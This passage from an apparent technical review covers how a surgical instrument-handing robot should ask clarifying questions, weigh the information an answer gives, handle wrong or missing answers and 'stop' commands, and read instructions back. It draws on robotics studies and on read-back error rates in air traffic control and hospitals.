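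Zhao and colleagues penalize questions more when the answers give the robot more information, which makes sense when testing how well it can search by itself. When a surgeon is answering, the penalty should instead reflect the effort of answering. "Long or short?" should carry a small penalty because it takes only one word to answer, even though the answer gives the robot a lot of information.

### Keeping conversation and movement apart

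Ramrakhya's robot used ready-made skills, so it did not have to learn how to move an arm. Lin and colleagues combined dialogue with learned movement on a real robot arm. In their system, Ask-to-Clarify, the planner is a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model that conducts the dialogue, and the executor is a neural network that moves the arm by generating short sequences of movements. A small adapter between them combines the planner's final instruction with the camera image.

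Training has two stages. The planner first learns from 1,150 written dialogues, each based on an image of the robot's workspace. A larger language model wrote the dialogues, and people checked them. Each dialogue contains an ambiguous instruction, one to three questions with answers, and a clear final instruction. The second stage keeps the planner's parameters fixed and trains only the adapter and the executor on 410 demonstrations.

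The planner had to stay frozen during the second stage. When the researchers let even part of it change, it lost its ability to resolve ambiguity, and the robot failed every trial in a test with fruit. With the planner frozen, the robot succeeded in 93% of trials. A hospital that retrained its robot to grip a new clamp could likewise destroy the robot's ability to ask about clamps, so the hospital would need to retest both gripping and asking.

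The planner controls the arm by producing special markers. If the instruction is ambiguous, it produces a marker that suspends the movement software and asks a question. It adds the answer to the conversation and checks again for ambiguity. Once the instruction is clear, it writes out the full instruction and checks whether the target is present. It then produces a second marker to start the movement or a third to refuse the task.

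The researchers ran 20 trials of each of 11 tasks, which involved putting fruit on a plate, pouring water, stacking blocks and dropping a cube through a slot. Ask-to-Clarify succeeded in 82.7% of the 220 trials. A widely used vision-language-action model, π0, succeeded in 79.1%, although it received clear instructions from the start. A third system used π0 with a prompted planner 36 times as large as Ask-to-Clarify's and succeeded in 78.2%.

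The gap between Ask-to-Clarify and the system with the larger planner is only 10 trials in 220, which isn't strong evidence that the trained planner is better. But the result does suggest that a small trained planner can perform as well as a much larger prompted one, and the small planner was also faster. The main comparison provides little information about unneeded questions, because every task began with an ambiguous instruction. Ask-to-Clarify also does not yet use speech, which would add the problem of misheard answers.

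### Simulated users who always answer

Reinforcement learning takes far more conversations than people could provide, so researchers simulate the user. In Ramrakhya's study, the simulated user always knew which object it wanted and always gave a truthful yes or no. But a real surgeon may give a vague answer, change their mind, or not hear the question.

A cooperative simulated user can also teach a robot to ask generic questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask questions on behalf of a software agent that handles customer requests. The model earned a reward when an answer raised the probability it assigned to the customer's true goal. If the simulated customer revealed the goal in response to a generic question, the model could earn the reward without learning to ask anything specific. The researchers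 therefore used a simulated customer who gave details only in reply to specific, relevant questions.

With this training, the agent completed 17.8% of tasks, compared with 15.4% when nobody asked questions and 14.9% when an untrained model did. Training also cut the model's interventions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task. The gain in success is small, but fewer interruptions would matter to a busy surgeon.

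Other simulated users are difficult in different ways. In Zhou's study, the user tires, and the chance of a useful answer falls with each question. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) describes a user who names the target only after the robot reports seeing it. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) treats a user's correction as possibly wrong, and weighs the penalty for accepting a false correction against the penalties for rejecting a true one and for asking.

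If a robot hears only correct answers to its questions during training, it has no reason to learn to check them. Suppose it is 90% sure that the surgeon wants the long curved clamp rather than the short curved one. It asks, but its speech recogniser confuses "long" and "short" 10% of the time. If the robot always follows the answer it hears, it fetches the right clamp 90% of the time, no more often than if it had not asked. When it hears "short", the two clamps are equally likely (0.10 × 0.90 = 0.90 × 0.10), so it should check the answer.

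If the simulated user always replies, the robot never encounters an unanswered question during training, so its behaviour when no one answers is hard to predict. A designer can add vague, wrong and missing answers to the simulation, but would need recordings of real surgical teams to know how often each occurs. Until those recordings are available, it would be safer to have separate software keep the arm still while a question is unanswered.

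### Trained judgement or a written rule

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) compared several ways of deciding when to ask, using the same language model. The test used written shopping conversations in which a customer might ask, "What size is that jacket?" The model received a list of the items the customer could mean. It could ask up to three questions about features such as brand or position, and a scripted customer always answered correctly. The model gained 1 point for a right choice and lost 1 point for a wrong one and 0.1 for each question.

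The table shows results for 2,483 requests, of which about a third were ambiguous.

| Method | Right item | Questions per request | Ambiguous requests with no question | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, never asks | 79.2% | 0 | 100% | 0.584 |
| Untrained, asks if less than 60% confident | 84.5% | 0.44 | 40% | 0.646 |
| Untrained, always asks once | 89.2% | 1.00 | 0% | 0.684 |
| Imitation of an ideal questioner | 99.0% | 0.43 | 0% | 0.938 |
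| Reinforcement learning on the whole model (GRPO) | 98.3% | 0.39 | 0% | 0.926 |
| Reinforcement learning on a separate chooser (BACE) | 99.2% | 0.43 | 0.1% | 0.940 |

All three trained models did much better than the confidence rule. However, that rule applied a fixed cut-off to the untrained model's own confidence, without calibration on labelled examples. The comparison therefore does not show that training would beat a calibrated rule such as KnowNo's.

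Imitation did almost as well as the best reinforcement learning method, but it doesn't account for the burden of asking a question. Its training penalizes an unneeded question and a wrong answer equally, as departures from the example. If the hospital decided that questions were twice as burdensome, the imitating model's behavior wouldn't change until someone trained it on new examples.

BACE, the method with the highest score, keeps the imitation model fixed and trains a small program to choose between that model's proposed question and its proposed answer. In more than 99% of decisions, the program followed the rule of asking while more than one item was still possible. A designer could write that rule in one line of code. The hard part for a robot is getting an accurate list of the possible objects, which the model in this test received in advance.

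Training can also give inconsistent results. Khebour and Krishnaswamy repeated a short version of BACE's training four times with the same random seed, and the scores on a separate set of requests ranged from 0.712 to 0.932. The worst model did not ask about 53% of the ambiguous requests. Longer training removed nearly all of this variation, but a hospital could not assume that a retrained robot would ask as reliably as before.

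Jang and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared two ways of keeping a robot still: retraining the model and using an explicit rule. Under the rule, the robot stays still if the model generates nearly the same movement for the given instruction as for an empty one. This worked for five of six models, wrongly blocking at most 5% of their real instructions, but it blocked 22% for the sixth, π0.5. Retraining was less predictable, with results that varied by random seed. The arm stayed in place in 87.5% to 100% of runs for one type of input, 1% to 57% for another, and 25% to 81% for a third. In most of the other runs, it drifted without touching anything.

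The main advantages of training are speed and the ability to learn patterns nobody has written down. CATWAY needs many model calls for each decision, while Ask-to-Clarify's planner can detect an ambiguity and write the question in one response. A trained robot might also learn which clamp usually follows which step of an operation. But learned patterns may not carry over to new situations, and the success rate of Ramrakhya's robot fell from 89.8% to 65.2% when the tasks required more questions than it had practised asking.

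An explicit rule is easier to inspect and change than a trained model. Hospital staff can read a threshold of 95%, discuss whether it is high enough, and raise it before a riskier operation. With a trained model, they would have to change the rewards, retrain it, and repeat the safety tests. Ramrakhya and colleagues, for example, trained a separate model for each limit on the number of questions.

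For the instrument-handing robot, it seems best to have a trained model generate the question and estimate how likely each clamp is to be the one requested, while a calibrated rule determines whether the arm may move. In a system like Ask-to-Clarify, the software could apply this rule just before it accepts the marker that starts the movement. Lin and colleagues did not test this check, but it would let the hospital adjust the rule's threshold without retraining the planner.

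## Wording the question and handling the answer

A robot asking which clamp the surgeon wants can word the question in four ways. An open question, such as "Which clamp?", leaves the whole answer to the surgeon. A yes-or-no question offers one candidate ("The long curved one?"). A list question names every candidate. A property question asks about a feature that divides the candidates ("Curved or straight?"). These forms differ in how much the robot learns from the answer, how long the surgeon has to listen, and how easy they are to answer.

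### How much an answer can settle

Information gain is the average amount by which an answer reduces the robot's uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. For candidates with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Suppose the robot gives the long curved clamp a probability of 0.4, the long straight one 0.3, the short straight one 0.2 and the short curved one 0.1. The entropy is then about 1.85 bits, slightly less than the 2 bits for four equally likely clamps.

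If the robot asks "The long curved one?", the surgeon says yes 40% of the time, which leaves no uncertainty. The other 60% of the time, three clamps remain, with an entropy of 1.46 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.6 × 1.46 = 0.88 bits, so the question removes 0.97 bits. "Curved or straight?" removes a full bit, because the probability that the surgeon wants one of the two curved clamps is 0.5.

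The table covers the case where the surgeon gives the right answer and the robot hears it correctly. The third column shows how often the robot would fetch the right clamp if it could ask only one question and then had to choose the most likely of the remaining clamps.

| Question | Uncertainty removed | Right clamp after one answer | Words to hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 0 bits | 40% | 0 |
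| "Long or short?" | 0.88 bits | 60% | 3 |
| "The long curved one?" | 0.97 bits | 70% | 4 |
| "Curved or straight?" | 1 bit | 70% | 3 |
| "Long curved, long straight, short straight or short curved?" | 1.85 bits | 100% | 9 |
| "Which clamp?" | up to 1.85 bits | up to 100% | 2 |

The list removes all uncertainty but takes the longest to hear. The open question is short, but it does so only if the surgeon names both features. If the surgeon says only "the curved one", 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain.

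The question with the highest information gain does not always lead to the shortest conversation. If the robot asks "Curved or straight?" and then "Long or short?", it always needs two questions to be certain. If it offers the clamps one at a time, starting with the most likely, it needs 1.9 questions on average, though the surgeon has to answer three questions 30% of the time. When the averages are this close, the designer should choose the questions that are easier to answer.

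### Lists and yes-or-no questions

Williams and Scheutz (2017), in *Resolution of Referential Ambiguity in Human-Robot Dialogue Using Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Pragmatics*, start from an earlier finding that people prefer a robot to list the options rather than ask a yes-or-no question about one of them. In their own experiment, 30 people imagined telling a robot to pick up "the mug" when a table held several mugs of different colours, then chose between a list of the mugs and the open question "Which mug would you like?"

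With two mugs, 70% preferred the list. With three, only 20% did, and with four or more, at most 13% did. The researchers recommend listing the options when there are two and asking an open or yes-or-no question when there are more. The experiment supports the open question but did not test the yes-or-no one.

In *Miscommunication Recovery in Physically Situated Dialogue*, Marge and Rudnicky (2015) showed 30 people scenes from a virtual building in which an operator gave a search-and-rescue robot an instruction such as "Move to the table". Participants then wrote what the robot should say. Of 285 responses to scenes with two possible matches for the instruction, 74% listed the options and 14% asked a yes-or-no question. The researchers had expected participants to save effort by asking about just one match.

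This shows how people word a question on a robot's behalf, which may differ from what they like to hear when they are busy. The instructions also ruled out questions like "which one?" because the operator had to be able to answer without a follow-up, but some participants wrote them anyway. Of the 73 responses to scenes with three candidates, 64% used a list and 33% used an open question. Both experiments suggest that lists become less popular as they get longer, but neither measured how quickly or accurately anyone answered.

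With two clamps, listing both is a reasonable default. With four, "Curved or straight?" keeps the question to two options. An open question would suit a surgeon who knows what is on the tray. In the longer account of the mug experiment, Williams and colleagues point out that both parties could see all the mugs. They add that people who don't share the robot's view may want a longer list because it tells them what is there. A surgeon looking into the wound may be in that position.

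The wording can also show whether the robot has understood the task. In the same experiment, 80% preferred "Would you like the red mug or the green mug?" to "Do you mean the red mug or the green mug?" The preferred version also sounds more polite, so the result does not prove that people valued the sign of understanding. In surgery, though, that sign can help catch mistakes. If the surgeon said "clamp" to tell an assistant to close a vessel, "Shall I hand you the curved clamp?" reveals that the robot took the word as a request for the instrument, while "Do you mean the curved clamp?" might not.

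When no object fits the instruction, a question alone can be confusing. Marge and Rudnicky's participants often had the robot state the problem and then offer an alternative. A robot could similarly say, "There is no angled clamp on the tray. Would you like the long curved one?"

People may also differ in the questions they find useful. In *Miscommunication Detection and Recovery in Situated Human Robot Dialogue*, a later study with six participants, a robot learned from past exchanges how to resolve similar problems. Models fitted to one person made the dialogue most efficient, but a general model agreed best with human judges. A hospital could start with general wording and adapt it to each surgeon later.

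### Making the question easy to answer

A question with high information gain is of little use if the person cannot answer it. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) choose the question with the highest gain and break ties by ease of answering. Their software treats all candidates as equally likely and considers six properties: colour, size, shape, printed text, material and illustrations. On the surgical tray, shape and size would each divide the four clamps into two pairs, so the two questions would tie at 1 bit each.

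To rank the properties, the researchers surveyed 1,200 people about everyday objects such as books, cups and stuffed toys. Participants looked at a picture, closed it, and ranked the object's properties by how memorable and useful they were for identifying it. Text or colour came first for most objects, and size came last in all six categories. By this ranking, the robot would ask "Curved or straight?" rather than "Long or short?" Surgeons who choose clamps by length might rank them differently, so a hospital should ask its own staff.

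The researchers then tested the questions on 120 scenes from a university campus. Participants saw a picture, an instruction such as "bring me a drink", and three questions, each from a different method using the same vision-language model. They answered each question and ranked the three by ease, with 1 as the easiest.

| How the model chose the question | Right object after one answer | Average rank for ease |
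|---|---|---|
| Information gain, with ease as tie-break | 88.5% | 1.36 |
| No restrictions | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| One property, chosen by the model | 73.7% | 1.97 |

Restricting the model to one property made its questions easier to answer but less successful, because it sometimes chose a property that did not separate the objects well. A designer therefore has to check both how easy a question is to answer and how well it separates the objects. The test did not include a version that used information gain without ranking questions by ease, so it cannot show how much the ranking contributed. Terashima and colleagues chose scenes in which one good question could identify the target, left out objects that the model failed to detect, and did not test recovery from a wrong answer.

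Using ease only to break ties may give it too little weight. Suppose the robot ends up with the wrong answer to "Curved or straight?" 10% of the time, because the surgeon misspeaks or the robot mishears. With the probabilities from the clamp example, the question removes only 0.53 bits of uncertainty instead of 1. If "Long or short?" gets a wrong answer only 1% of the time, it removes 0.81 bits and is the better question, although it came second in the table. A designer who can measure error rates should include them when calculating information gain.

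### Asking about the situation

Sometimes the person does not know the detail the robot needs. In *A Model-Agnostic Approach for Semantically Driven Disambiguation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Dogan, Patel and colleagues, 2024), ten people watched a video of a cluttered home and then, from memory, each told a robot to fetch eight objects. Only 29 of the 80 instructions gave the correct room and place. Of the rest, 22 were ambiguous, 16 were wrong and 13 gave no location. Asking these people "Where is it?" would often have produced another guess.

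The researchers' software instead asks about the object's condition, such as whether a cup is full or empty, because a full cup is unlikely to be in a cabinet. The software estimates the probability of each room and, if it is not confident enough, asks about the property with the highest information gain. After choosing a room, it repeats the process to choose a place within it. It asks at most two questions and then makes its best guess.

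The main test used 713 descriptions of 20 objects. Without questions, the best of the researchers' own models named the right room on its first guess 22% of the time and the right place 21% of the time. With questions, these rates rose to 72% and 61%. With questions chosen at random, they were 58% and 50%, so asking any relevant question produced most of the improvement. GPT-4o improved less, from 46% to 50% for rooms and from 31% to 45% for places.

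The answers came from a table that three annotators had filled in, and the software skipped any question the table did not cover. Real users would sometimes be wrong about whether the cup was full. Still, the approach could help when a surgeon cannot remember which clamps are on the tray. The robot could ask "Is the vessel deep?" and infer that a long clamp would suit. Because this inference could be wrong, the robot should name the clamp before fetching it.

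### Objecting before clarifying

A question about details can imply that the robot is willing to carry out the instruction. *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) reports a study in which 58 people watched videos of a person and a robot in a laboratory. Half saw the person tell the robot to knock over a computer, and the robot ask whether to knock over the left or the right one. The other half saw an instruction and a question about inspecting a computer instead.

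Before and after the exchange, participants rated how permissible it would be to knock over a computer, and how permissible the robot would think it was. The first group's ratings rose on both questions by about one standard deviation compared with the inspection group, a large effect. However, only the first group heard a person ask for the damage, and that request might have made the act seem more acceptable whatever the robot said.

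A second experiment, reported in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020), dealt with this problem by keeping the request the same for everyone. Eighty people watched a video in which a person told a robot to steal "the cash box" when there were two. In one version, the robot asked which box to steal, and in the other, it said it could not steal either because stealing was forbidden. People who heard the objection rated the theft as less permissible and the robot's response as more appropriate. The robot's response must therefore have caused the difference, though the experiment cannot show whether the question weakened the norm against stealing or the objection strengthened it. Both studies measured opinions about a video, so neither shows that people would behave differently.

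The robot's objection came from software that checks every reading of an ambiguous instruction before it speaks. It simulates each reading and sets aside any that the robot cannot or must not carry out. What happens next depends on how many are left:

- **None:** the robot explains why it cannot carry out any of them.
- **One:** it says which reading it is assuming and starts to act.
- **Several:** it asks the person to choose among those only.

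The rule for one remaining reading is risky in surgery. Suppose the surgeon asks for "the curved clamp" and the long one is no longer sterile. Only the short one remains, but by the earlier probabilities, the surgeon wants the long one 80% of the time. The robot should say, "The long curved clamp isn't sterile. Do you want the short one?" and wait for an answer. Jackson and Williams suggest this kind of confirmation where a wrong assumption could have serious consequences.

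Checking every possible interpretation becomes impractical when an instruction has too many. For "Take the thing to the place", Jackson and Williams suggest that the robot offer two or three likely interpretations followed by "or did you mean something else?", or name the unclear words. Either would help the person more than "Can you be more specific?"

### When the answer is vague, wrong or missing

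A reply may not give the robot all the information it needs. If the robot asks "Which clamp?" and the surgeon says "the long one", the robot should keep that detail and ask only "Curved or straight?" Hromei, Borazio and colleagues (2025), in *Training Multi-Modal LLMs through Dialogue Planning for HRI*, trained models to do this in a block-building game. Before each question, the model lists the types of information it still lacks, such as the number and colour of the blocks. After each reply, it checks whether the person gave relevant information and rewrites the list. When nothing is missing, it summarises the whole command for the person to confirm.

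The robot also needs to accept "I don't know" as an answer. In a user study for *ProCompNav* (2026), on robots that search for a particular object, participants could answer yes, no or don't know. Without the last option, a person may guess, and the robot would treat the guess as fact. If the person doesn't know, the robot should ask about something else, such as the vessel's depth.

A wrong answer is harder to spot because it may sound clear. The robot should check any answer that goes against a strong expectation, as in the earlier example with "long" and "short". An answer that fits none of the candidates may be part of another conversation. Williams and colleagues suggest that if the surgeon has already started talking to someone else, the robot may need to wait for that conversation to end before asking.

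A robot should not treat silence as consent unless it has good reason to think the surgeon heard its announcement. Suppose the robot is 80% sure that the surgeon wants the long curved clamp, and says it will fetch that one unless someone objects. Suppose also that the surgeon objects to 90% of the wrong announcements they hear. If the surgeon hears every announcement, silence raises the robot's confidence to 98%. If the surgeon hears only half of them, silence raises it to just 88%.

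A safer rule is to keep the arm still, repeat the question once with the surgeon's name, and then tell the scrub nurse that the request is still open. If the surgeon has answered but the robot has reached its limit on questions, it should also turn to the nurse rather than guess, as the software in Dogan's study does. These rules are based on the harm a wrong clamp could cause and have not been tried in an operating room. How long the robot should wait before repeating the question is also an open question.

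### New instructions during the task

People sometimes give a robot a new instruction before it has finished the last one. The household robot in *CIRRA* then chooses whether to fit the new task into the current one, queue it, ask for clarification, or, if the new task is urgent, interrupt what it is doing. If the task is not urgent, the software keeps every existing step in its original order and adds new steps only where the robot will already be in the right place.

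The timing depends on a label that the designer gives each skill:

- **Immediate:** the robot can pause at any time, as when it is walking.
- **Safe point:** it can pause at the next stable stage, such as after it has released a cube onto a stack.
- **Uninterruptible:** it has to finish first, as when one hand is holding a can and the other is putting a ball into it.

In a written test with 120 situations, CIRRA chose the right one of four responses 74.2% of the time. The best system that rewrote its whole plan was right in 44.2%, and some of these systems dropped or reordered earlier tasks in many of the situations. A language model that just picked one of the four responses was right in 59.2%. With a larger model, its gap with CIRRA shrank to about four percentage points (87.5% against 91.6%). CIRRA's designers wrote the correct answers according to their own rules, which favours their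 system.

On a real humanoid robot, the software interrupted the current skill at the correct moment in all 125 trials. The alternatives did so in at most 51.6% of trials on average, but they did not use the labels, so the result mainly shows the value of labelling skills in advance. A surgical robot could use the same labels, with reaching towards the tray marked "immediate" and closing the gripper marked "safe point".

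A changed order needs a fifth response, because the surgeon may want to replace a task rather than add one. If the surgeon asks for a curved clamp and then says "the straight one instead", a robot that keeps every existing step will bring both. The robot has to cancel the first request and, if it has already gripped the curved clamp, put it back.

A correction may also be incomplete. If the robot reaches for the long curved clamp and the surgeon says "No", it is still unclear which of the other three clamps the surgeon wants. In the example, 1.46 bits of uncertainty remain. The robot should pause and ask about those three rather than move on to the next most likely one.

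### Why "stop" should take effect at once

The command "stop" should halt the arm without confirmation. An arm moving at 25 centimetres per second travels half a metre during a two-second exchange of "Did you say stop?" and "Yes", and in that time it may hit what the surgeon wanted it to avoid.

Missing a real "stop" is also much worse than stopping by mistake, because it could injure someone rather than just delay the surgeon by a few seconds. Suppose it is 100 times as bad. By the expected-cost rule, the robot should then halt whenever the probability that someone told it to stop is above 1/101, or about 1%. It should therefore halt even if the surgeon may have been talking to someone else, and ask "Shall I continue?" once it has stopped.

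The drone system described earlier asks the operator to confirm a command to abort a mission, even when it heard the words clearly. The two rules are compatible if the designer separates stopping from abandoning the task. Halting an arm is easy to reverse, but calling off a mission may not be. A surgical robot should halt at once and ask for confirmation only before it discards the request, puts the clamp back or starts moving again.

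CIRRA's labels determine when the robot may start another task. An uninterruptible skill has to finish before a new instruction takes effect, which would be dangerous if that instruction were "stop", so "stop" should bypass the labels. The test did include the words "stop it now", but they referred to a garage door closing on a car, not to the robot's own movement.

Designers also have to decide what stopping means for each task. A robot carrying a clamp should hold still and keep its grip, because opening the gripper could drop the clamp into the wound. But if the surgeon has already grasped the clamp, the robot should let go. A robot pressing on a bleeding vessel may need to keep pressing.

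A spoken "stop" should reach the motors through a small, separate program that listens only for that word and similar ones. If the command had to pass through the language model, it could arrive too late, or the model could misinterpret it. Speech recognition can still fail in a noisy room, so the team also needs a physical stop button within reach of someone whose hands are free.

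## Reading the instruction back and reporting completion

Most instructions can wait a second or two while the robot reads back what it has understood, a practice also used in hospitals and air traffic control, but "stop" should take effect at once. Unlike a clarification question, a read-back can expose an error the robot has not noticed, such as hearing "straight" when a surgeon said "curved". It works only if the speaker is listening and a wrong repeat sounds different from the original.

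### What hospitals have found

Koczmara, Jelincic and Perri, in *Communication of medication orders by telephone*, describe a physician who ordered "15 mg" of hydralazine, a drug that lowers blood pressure. The nurse heard "50 mg" and gave it. Within minutes the patient's heart raced and blood pressure dropped sharply, though a rapid infusion of fluids restored it. If the nurse had first repeated the dose as "five zero", the physician would probably have noticed the error.

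Cases like this show how a read-back could prevent harm, but not how often it does. For surgery, some of the evidence is only staff opinion. In *Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery*, Prabhakar, Cooper and colleagues (2012) sent a questionnaire to 180 surgeons, anesthesiologists, nurses and technicians at a Denver hospital, and 92 replied. Of these, 84% agreed that read-backs would significantly reduce spoken errors and improve safety, and 92% thought they would help when someone requests an important task affecting patient safety. The most common objection was time, which 62% saw as a significant barrier.

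The survey did not measure errors, and its design may have encouraged agreement, because the invitation explained the hypothesis and came from the office of the director of orthopaedic surgery. Only three scrub technicians and no scrub nurses replied, so the answers reveal little about the people whose work an instrument-handing robot would take over. 65% of respondents thought that surgical staff already used read-backs appropriately, although the hospital used them only for critical test results. These respondents may have been content with this narrow use, or may have counted ordinary replies as read-backs.

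The review *Non-technical skills and teamwork in trauma* (Alexandrino, Martinho and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study that linked closed-loop communication to faster and more efficient work during resuscitation. This link does not show that teams made fewer mistakes, and teams that communicate this way may also be better trained in other respects. Researchers can measure errors more directly in aviation, where they can replay recordings and count them.

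### How often read-backs fail in air traffic control

An air traffic controller gives an instruction by radio, and the pilot reads it back. The controller corrects any mistake and otherwise usually moves on to the next aircraft.

In *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, Cardosi (1994) examined 48 hours of recordings from ten airport towers. Among 8,444 messages of substance, pilots made 19 read-back errors, and controllers left 7 of them uncorrected, or 0.8 per 1,000 messages.

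A more recent study covers en route control, which handles aircraft between airports. In *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control*, Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017) found 9 errors in 1,169 instructions, including 2 that controllers left uncorrected. They note that these rates are close to those in Cardosi's 1993 study of en route control.

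Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2006) report much higher rates in *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance*. They analysed about 52 hours of recordings from five of the busiest approach-control centres in the United States, which guide aircraft into and out of airports. Of 11,159 messages, 688 led to a faulty read-back. These read-backs contained 723 errors, and controllers left 665 uncorrected. For comparison, they cite a 1996 study of approach control by Cardosi and two co-workers.

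Multiplying the share of messages with a wrong read-back by the share left uncorrected gives an estimate of how many errors get through.

| Recordings | Messages with a wrong read-back | Errors left uncorrected | Uncorrected errors per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route, 1993 | 0.76% | 11% | 0.8 |
| Airport towers, 1994 | 0.2% | 37% | 0.8 |
| Approach control, 1996 | about 1% | 40% | about 4 |
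| Approach control, 2006 | 6.2% | 92% | 60 |
| En route, 2017 | 0.77% | 22% | 1.7 |

The 2006 figure is slightly higher than the product of the two rates because some read-backs contained several errors. The 2017 figure is based on only two uncorrected errors, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 6 per 1,000.

Most of the gap between the 2006 study and the others probably comes from what the researchers counted as an error. Prinzo and colleagues applied the official phraseology strictly. If a controller said "one seven zero knots" and the pilot answered "seventy knots", they counted an error, even though no airliner could fly that slowly. Nearly two-thirds of the errors were omissions, and controllers corrected only 8 of these 461. Observers who sit with controllers commonly hear them whisper "close enough" after such a read-back, so controllers do notice some of the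 errors they leave uncorrected. With looser scoring, which ignored many omissions, the error rate fell from 6.2% to 1.3%.

Strict scoring had an even clearer effect in a later study of en route control. In *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009) classed about 71% of pilots' replies as faulty, but only 4% contained a substituted or transposed item, and the rest left something out.

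Scoring does not explain the whole difference, though. In the 2006 recordings, pilots read back a wrong number 128 times, and controllers corrected only 38 of these errors. The 90 uncorrected errors alone amount to 8 per 1,000 messages, about twice the 1996 estimate for all errors. The 2006 recordings came only from busy periods, while the 1996 ones also covered moderate traffic, so controllers in 2006 may have had less time to listen or reply.

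The low figures may also be underestimates. In Cardosi's tower recordings, pilots acknowledged about a third of the messages with only a word such as "roger" or a click of the microphone. If any of these pilots had misunderstood, the recordings would not have shown it.

Few uncorrected read-back errors lead to danger. In *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017) estimate that one in 163,000 contributes to an aircraft entering a runway without permission. They assume one read-back error per hour on every tower frequency, apparently around the clock. That rate comes from studies that left out the quietest hours, so they probably overcount errors and understate the risk of each one. Controllers can also watch what the aircraft does next. A surgeon looking into a wound may not be watching the robot, so a wrong read-back during surgery could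 go unnoticed for longer.

### Long and fast messages

In the 2006 recordings, longer messages led to more errors. Prinzo and colleagues measured length by the number of topics, such as heading, altitude or speed. Pilots made read-back errors after 3.8% of messages with one topic, 6.1% with two, 8.5% with three and 25.7% with four.

Part of this increase is expected, because a longer message contains more to get wrong. If each topic had an independent 3.8% chance of an error, the error rates would be about 7.5% for two topics, 11% for three and 14% for four. The actual rates were slightly lower than this for two or three topics and much higher for four. The figures therefore support avoiding a fourth item, but they don't suggest that splitting every instruction into single items would prevent errors. In their 2009 study, Prinzo and colleagues recommend at most three topics per message.

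Message length was not the only cause of read-back errors, and it made a clear difference only for aircraft coming in to land, when pilots are busiest. In Cardosi's tower recordings, length made almost no difference, and pilots made no errors in reading back messages with nine or more pieces of information. Cardosi suggests that they knew roughly what to expect or were ready to write it down. In the 1993 en route study, however, messages with five or more pieces of information made up 4% of the total but accounted for 26% of the read-back errors.

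Speaking quickly also causes trouble. Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998), in *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors*, describe a laboratory study in which the same controller gave the same complex instructions at two speeds. At 156 words per minute, 5% of the instructions led to a wrong read-back or a request to repeat, compared with 12% at 210 words per minute.

A robot can store a long instruction without forgetting any of it, but the surgeon has to check the read-back from memory and can miss an error. In one incident in Cardosi and colleagues' report, a controller told a pilot to climb to 10,000 feet and to turn after passing 3,000. The pilot read back "13" and "2". The controllers noticed the wrong altitude for the turn but missed the one for the climb. If a surgeon asks for a clamp, a suture and more light in one sentence, the robot should therefore read back each item at a moderate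 pace, just before acting on it.

### When the repeat sounds like the original

A read-back cannot expose an error if the right and wrong versions sound alike. Koczmara and colleagues describe an anesthesiologist who telephoned an order for fentanyl, a strong painkiller, at a rate of 50 to 100 micrograms per hour. The nurse wrote down 5,200. The dose seemed large, so the nurse read it back several times, and the anesthesiologist did not object.

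"Fifty-two hundred" sounds almost the same as "fifty to a hundred". The anesthesiologist presumably heard the intended range each time, and the nurse took the lack of an objection as approval of 5,200. A pharmacist discovered the error by calling about the dose.

Repeating a message is much less useful when every repeat can fail for the same reason. If a listener missed 40% of wrong read-backs and each repeat gave an independent chance to notice, about 6% of errors would go unnoticed after three repeats (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If the correct and mistaken versions sound identical, all the errors go unnoticed, and the receiver becomes more confident with each repeat.

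Even checking with a third person may not help. In another of Koczmara and colleagues' cases, a hematologist ordered argatroban, a drug that prevents blood clots. The surgeon who took the call heard "Orgaran", a different drug for similar patients, and ordered that from the pharmacist. The pharmacist called the hematologist to check, but the hematologist heard "Orgaran" as "argatroban" and confirmed it. The pharmacist prepared the wrong drug, felt uneasy about the dose, and called again about ten minutes later. They discovered the mistake on this second call, before the patient received the drug.

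### Hearing what one expects

People who expect a particular message can also mishear words that sound quite different from it. Cardosi and colleagues analysed 386 incident reports, most of them from pilots. Expectation contributed to 13% of the incidents, making it the second most common factor, after similar call signs.

In one case, controllers had told a crew to expect runway 18 right, and the crew had recently seen construction on 18 left. The approach controller then apparently cleared them for 18 left. The crew members all wore headsets, yet they heard and read back "right", and the controller did not stop them. In another case, a first officer asked to fly directly to a navigation point. The controller answered "unable", but the captain heard "when able". The first officer replied with only the flight number, so the controller had no chance to notice the misunderstanding.

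Controllers also expect correct read-backs, because they hear them more than 99% of the time, so a rare wrong one is easy to miss. In 18% of the errors in the reports, the read-back was correct but the controller had not said what they meant. A surgeon could similarly say "straight" while thinking "curved", and then approve the robot's accurate repeat.

People report these incidents voluntarily, and usually only when something has gone wrong, so the percentages do not show how common each error is in ordinary flights.

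If a robot's language model has learned that a curved clamp usually comes next, the robot may interpret an unclear word as "curved". If the surgeon said "straight" because this operation is unusual, the surgeon then has to notice that the read-back is wrong.

### What the robot should say and show

The robot should say each digit of a number separately, so that 15 is hard to confuse with 50. If a surgeon tells it to raise a camera by 15 millimetres, it should answer "one five millimetres". Koczmara and colleagues recommend adding "one five" after "fifteen" when saying a drug dose, and Canadian railways require the same for two-digit numbers in radio orders.

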